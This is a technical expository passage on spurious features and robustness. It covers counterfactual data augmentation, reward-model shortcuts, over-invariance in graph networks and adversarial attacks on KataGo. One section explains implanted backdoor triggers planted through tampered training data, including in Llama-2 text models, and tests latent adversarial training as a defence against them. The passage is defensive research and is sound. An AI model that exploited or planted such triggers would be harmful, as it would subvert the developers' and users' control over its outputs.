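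The two-feature task shows why this can succeed where local robustness fails. An editor who changes only the object in the original inputs, (1, 4) and (−1, −4), adds (−1, 4) with label −1 and (1, −4) with label +1. The background then no longer predicts the label. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1, the smallest distance from any of the four inputs to the boundary is w₁ − 4|w₂|. This is largest when w₂ is zero, so the classifier with the largest margin now uses only the object.

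Counterfactual pairs can also reveal that a budget is too large. The inputs (1, 4) and (−1, 4) are only 2 apart, so no classifier could be robust at both with the earlier budget of 1.5. The original data do not show this conflict.

The method depends on an editor who knows which features are proper, and it removes only the shortcuts that the edits break. Edits can also create new shortcuts. If editors usually reverse a sentence by adding "not", a model may learn that "not" signals the reversed label. Something similar could already happen in MNLI, where 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could treat negation as an exception and otherwise keep the rule.

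Experiments by McCoy and colleagues suggest how easily this happens. At first, BERT was right on all pairs in which a passive sentence implies its active form, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". They then retrained it on HANS-like pairs, leaving out this type but keeping the passive pairs that are not entailments. BERT's accuracy on the omitted type fell to 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "no entailment", which is no better a rule than word overlap.

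Other kinds of pairs transferred better. On a separate set of sentences with comparisons, such as "more nasty than", the full set of extra pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailment cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) also reports that adding syntactically difficult examples to MNLI had uneven effects, greatly reducing reliance on word overlap but having a smaller effect on the subsequence shortcut. The added examples also lowered accuracy where the overlap rule gives the right answer, as expected if the model had stopped using the rule.

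### Hidden perturbations and implanted triggers

People can only build counterfactual data for a shortcut they already know about. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that nobody has identified, and used implanted triggers as one test. A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a pattern that a model has learned to link to a particular answer because someone tampered with its training data. It may be a patch in a picture or a keyword in a text.

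A trigger is a clear example of a stable but improper feature. It is unrelated to the task, yet it can determine the answer whatever else the input contains. A classifier can respond to a trigger and still be locally robust on ordinary inputs. For example, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a standard 224 by 224 picture, and an attacker who can change each colour value by only 4 steps cannot draw it. If the patch is already there, small changes elsewhere may well leave the wrong answer in place.

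Latent adversarial training keeps the objective of adversarial training but applies the perturbation to hidden activations. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The earlier classifier, which uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₃, shows why latent training might remove a trigger that the trainer has never seen. Suppose x₃ is now a hidden value that stays at zero unless the trigger is present. Turning it on through the input would require drawing the whole patch, but a small perturbation to the hidden values is enough. Latent training therefore pushes the network to reduce the weight on x₃, which doesn't change its outputs on clean data.

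The same argument does not apply to a background that predicts the label in the clean data. Removing the weight on that feature would raise the loss, so there is no clear reason to expect latent training to do so. Success against triggers is therefore weak evidence that the method would remove ordinary shortcuts.

Casper and colleagues first trained each network on data with eight implanted triggers, then trained it further on clean data with latent perturbations, input perturbations, or random hidden perturbations. For text, they perturbed the embeddings instead of the input because gradients cannot act on words directly. They varied the perturbation budget, saved each network at several points, and plotted accuracy on clean data against robustness. The best trade-offs form a curve, and a larger area under it is better. The table compares latent training with input or embedding training.

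| Task and model | Unforeseen attacks or unwanted text | Implanted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Images (ResNet-50) | Latent gain 68% larger | Latent gain 68% larger for patches, 1.5% larger for natural features |
| Classifying descriptions of injury (DeBERTa-v3-large) | Latent gain 1.1% larger | Latent gain 1.0% larger |
| Generating text (Llama-2-7b-chat, Anthropic data) | About equal | Latent better |
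| Generating text (Llama-2-7b-chat, BeaverTails data) | Latent better | Embedding better |

The image results are the strongest. The 18 kinds of unforeseen attack came from the benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, and none was limited by the usual norms. Ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to these attacks, although some runs made it less vulnerable.

The advantage of latent training almost disappeared for triggers made from natural features, meaning things already present in some of the pictures. These triggers are the most like ordinary spurious features, so there is little reason to expect latent training to stop a network from relying on backgrounds. In the text classifier, each trigger was a single mislabelled example that appeared 250 times in the training data. Removing such a trigger is more like making the network forget a memorised text than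 changing the features it uses.

The text results are also much less convincing. Differences of about 1% could easily come from tuning, and latent training had one more setting to tune, the layer, which Casper and colleagues chose by trying several and looking for good clean and robust performance. In text generation, the same eight triggers gave opposite results with the two datasets. Some runs of all three methods strengthened a trigger. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent training is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more effort to set up.

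### Reward models that favour form over content

Most of these language experiments used models that are small by the standards of 2026, so their exact failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The same problem affects reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can select or reinforce the better ones. A reward model r often learns from pairs in which people preferred response y_w to response y_l for the same prompt x. Training then maximises the average of

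$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Anything that differs between preferred and rejected responses can increase this quantity. If people preferred the longer response in most pairs, giving a higher score to length will help, whether or not length made those responses better.

A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in most classifiers, because developers optimise for the reward model's score. When a system generates 64 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a small bias towards longer responses can repeatedly determine which one it keeps.

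Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models by altering the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark, RewardBench, in 28 ways. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Most affected both responses equally, so the models should still have ranked the better response first. All the models lost accuracy, and some scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the best one on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

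The clearest case of a shortcut was in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct response gave its final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats without changing the reasoning, one model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. Since 73% is well above chance, the model was also using some of the content, but much less than its original score suggested.

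To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response y as ỹ and penalised any difference between the two scores. If s is the score that people gave, the loss is the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of the same kind of reward model with and without this penalty.

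| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training: original / altered | With paraphrase penalty: original / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original inputs, and only 3.6 points came from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop became smaller only because accuracy fell more on the original inputs.

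On the other three parts, the model did improve on altered inputs, including those with kinds of changes it had not trained on. For reasoning, the drop under changes other than paraphrase shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the drop under paraphrase grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. This is some evidence that training for one kind of stability can reduce reliance on other superficial features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to compare training methods for reward models built on three language models.

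Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the more robust model's choices to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons, and the result held under stricter controls for length. But the same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so its judgements were not fully independent of the method. Wu and colleagues note that human evaluation might give further insight.

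The paraphrase penalty has no counterpart for edits that should change the score. For example, adding "not" can turn a correct medical answer into a dangerous one, but a reward model that scores both versions the same is not penalized. None of the benchmark's 28 changes is designed to expose this error either. Wu and colleagues describe tests of sensitivity to changed meaning as complementary to their own.

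## Graphs and Go: tasks with a correct answer that does not depend on human judgement

To test a model for over-invariance, researchers have to know when changing an input changes the correct answer. For altered digits and reading questions, people had to judge this. Tasks that use synthetic data or board games depend less on human judgement. When researchers generate data from a known formula, they can calculate the best possible answer before and after changing any input. In a board game, the rules determine who won.

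### Small changes to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a citation network, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A classifier might predict a paper's topic from its words and the papers it is linked to. Graph neural networks do this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

Researchers usually measure a change to a graph by the number of links an attacker adds or removes. A few changes can be drastic for a node with few links. Papers in Cora, a standard citation network, have 3.9 links on average, so four removals can cut a typical paper off from all its neighbours. It is also hard to tell by looking at the altered graph whether the paper's topic should now be different.

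In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by generating graphs of 1,000 nodes from a known formula. Each node is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and its 21 features come from a Gaussian centred on its class mean. Two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't, which gives each node about as many same-class and different-class links as a paper in Cora. The distance between the class means, K, measured in standard deviations, determines how informative the features are.

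Suppose a new node has s links to class A and d links to class B, and the other nodes divide evenly between the classes. The log odds that it belongs to class A are then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{f_A(x)}{f_B(x)} + (s-d)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

where f_A(x) and f_B(x) measure how likely the node's features x are under each class. The last logarithm is about 1.44, so each extra link to class A multiplies the odds of class A by about 4.2. The optimal classifier chooses the class with the higher odds.

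Take a node with three links to its own class, A, and one to class B, and suppose that its features favour neither class. An attacker adds links to class B one at a time:

| Links added | Links to A and B | Odds (A to B) | Optimal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 17.8 to 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 4.2 to 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 to 4.2 | B |

The optimal label flips at the third change. Removing a link to class A has the same effect as adding one to class B, so any mix of three such changes is enough. The node's features can raise or lower that number. If they favour A by 10 to 1, the label flips at the fourth change, and if they favour B by 5 to 1, it flips at the first.

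### How often the budget includes a change of label

Gosch and colleagues measured how often adding a given number of links changes a node's optimal label. The table shows the percentage of test nodes affected, and its column headings give the best accuracy possible from the features alone.

| Links added to the other class | K = 0.1 (51%) | K = 1 (68%) | K = 2 (83%) | K = 4 (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
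| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| As many as the node already has | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| Two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 24.8% |

At K = 1, a budget of three link changes is enough to change the label of nearly half the nodes. Many studies allow far more changes to a single node, because they set one budget for the whole graph. In Cora, a budget of 5% of the links allows 263 changes, which the attacker may concentrate on a few papers.

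Some researchers also require the attacker to preserve the distribution of link counts across the graph, but this doesn't protect the labels. An attacker can take one link between two A nodes and another between two B nodes, and swap their ends so that each A node is linked to a B node. Every node still has the same number of links, but two links within classes have become links between classes. Gosch and colleagues tested this requirement on a second type of synthetic graph and found that it made almost no difference to over-invariance.

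### Graph networks that keep their answer too long

Gosch and colleagues measured over-invariance, which they call over-robustness, by first counting how many link changes a classifier withstands at each node. They then calculated what share of this robustness lies beyond the point where the optimal label flips. If a classifier keeps its answer through four changes to the example node, and we count the tie as no change, two of the four are legitimate and the share is 50%. This share doesn't measure how often a classifier is wrong.

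The table gives results at K = 1, with an attack budget equal to the target node's number of links. The "look-alike" attack adds links to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. Nettack, an established attack, chooses links that should mislead a simple graph network.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Over-invariant share, look-alike attack | Over-invariant share, Nettack |
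|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (graph network) | 81.2% | 25.7% | 6.0% |
| GAT (graph network) | 80.8% | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | 79.9% | 26.8% | 15.7% |
| Network that ignores links | 64.6% | 30.7% | 28.4% |
| Label propagation | 89.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 87.6% | 19.3% | 2.0% |

All the graph networks were over-invariant, but the degree depended on the attack. The look-alike attack exploits a difference in inputs: the optimal classifier uses the known classes of a node's neighbours, while the graph networks use only the neighbours' features and links. A neighbour from class B with features typical of class A can therefore count as evidence for A, so some of the over-invariance comes from missing information rather than from the networks' training.

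Label propagation supplies this information by passing known labels along the links. Adding it to GCN's predictions raised accuracy and reduced the over-invariant share under both attacks. A model can therefore become less over-invariant by using better evidence, without training on altered graphs.

The network that ignores links is perfectly robust to link changes. It does this by discarding proper features, since links raise the best possible accuracy at K = 1 from 68.4% to 91.7%. Any classifier that withstood every look-alike attack within the budget would also have an over-invariant share of 30.7%. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether existing defences for graph networks add legitimate robustness or over-invariance.

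The "correct" label in these experiments is the best guess from the evidence, which may differ from the node's true class. The coin toss decides the class before any links exist, and an attacker who adds links later does not change it. Whether a classifier is wrong to keep its answer after the best guess changes therefore depends on whether the links still reflect the node's class. A classifier that still answers "spam" after a spammer links to many genuine users is right, but one that still answers "genuine" after someone takes over a genuine user's account and starts linking to spammers is wrong. Gosch and colleagues have a case like the second in mind when they describe label propagation as a defence.

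### Robustness without a loss of accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy in classifying a newly added node. Their definition of robustness counts two errors: changing the answer when the optimal label stays the same, and keeping it when the optimal label changes. Any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus these two errors is optimal, provided the available classifiers include an optimal one. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an optimal classifier changes its answer exactly when the optimal label does. The definition in effect gives each node its own budget, which is possible only because the formula for the data is known.

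In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness does reduce accuracy. The attack gives the weak features values typical of the other class. Under the original data distribution, the optimal label for the attacked input would usually be that other class, so by this standard a classifier that keeps its original answer is over-invariant.

Another theorem shows that a classifier can avoid both robustness errors and still be useless. One that always gives the opposite of the optimal answer makes neither error, because the definitions count only inputs that the classifier got right before the change.

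There is no known formula for the optimal label in real graphs. Gosch and colleagues tested a GCN on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven classes, by gradually adding links between test papers and papers from one other class. Among papers that started with one link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten added links. In the synthetic graphs, the optimal label of a node with one link and neutral features would change at the second added link. The comparison suggests over-invariance, but a paper's words may identify its topic well enough to outweigh ten misleading links, as informative features do at K = 4. Gosch and colleagues therefore present over-invariance on Cora-ML as a conjecture.

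### How a weak opponent beats a strong Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It learns by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the size of this search in "visits". Recent versions play better than any human with only 64 visits.

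*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version that used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it does not win by playing Go well.

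The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The usual defence is to capture the small group first, which amateurs manage almost every time. One of the paper's authors learned to play the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

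KataGo loses the game under the rules, so its error does not depend on how anyone perceives the board. But Go has no equivalent of the formula that gives the optimal answer for every synthetic graph, because nobody can calculate perfect play on a full board. Identifying the losing move therefore takes analysis, but only a little in these positions.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

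The first was already part of KataGo's own training. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries that beat it. One used a different ring. The other used a "gift" attack (the name comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*), in which KataGo gives away two stones for no valid reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

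The developers added positions from both attacks to the program's training. The ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0%. A new adversary that used a larger ring then beat the updated program.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. The final version usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. It was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended version, but both were still far stronger than any human.

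The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the error came from the way convolutional networks combine information from nearby points. The new program was about as strong as top human players. The original adversary, which had never played it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Win rate (defender's visits per move) | Adversary's training compute, relative to defender's |
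|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, continued from round eight | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
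| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because it includes training the original adversary and because the transformer program had little training. Adapting the adversary took less compute than training the transformer.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row almost stopped winning once the defended program searched more. But when the defended program used 512 visits, the adversary still won 13% of games without any search of its own, so its wins did not depend on searching more than its opponent.

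### Missing positions or a missing concept

*Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the experiments, notes that the defended programs' robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries. Each program resisted the attacks it had trained on, but new adversaries beat it with rings of a different size or with a different group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so the differences that defeated the programs have little effect on whether a ring is safe.

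Tseng and colleagues go further and argue that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. Several results fit this explanation. The transformer misjudged a ring on a board as small as 11 by 11, so board size and convolution are unlikely to be the whole cause. It also became more vulnerable to the original adversary during training as its ordinary play improved. *ResTNet*, a 2024 paper they cite, found that a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

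But win rates don't measure what a network represents. A network might judge most rings correctly and fail on a few unusual ones that an adversary has learned to produce. One of the new ring adversaries almost always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that earlier training had left it fewer weaknesses to exploit. They also think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defender.

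A better test of whether the network lacks the concept would hold back whole families of rings, train on increasingly varied examples of the others, and measure errors on the held-back families. If errors fell steadily as variety increased, the original problem was probably too little variety in training; if they stayed high, the network probably had not learned the general rule.

### What Go can show about local robustness

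The Go adversary chooses legal moves and can lead the game into positions unlike any that KataGo meets in normal play. It has no perturbation budget, and the correct evaluation may change from move to move. The defences are adversarial training only in the broad sense of training against an opponent. Their failure is closer to that of image classifiers under unforeseen attacks, so it is not evidence about how training inside a small ball affects features.

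Two explanations that are available for images do not apply to Go. The mismatch cannot come from peculiarities of human vision, because KataGo loses under the rules of the game. The task itself also does not force a choice between ordinary strength and robustness, because perfect play would be best against every opponent. Training against known attacks still did not lead the programs to judge rings reliably by the proper feature, whether the opponent can capture the group.

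Small changes to Go positions could test local robustness more directly, but a fixed limit on the number of changes would have the same problem as in text, because a single stone on a group's last empty point decides whether the group survives. Researchers could build pairs of ring positions that differ by one stone, with the ring safe in one and lost in the other, and play out the captures to confirm each result. A program that gave both positions the same evaluation would be over-invariant.
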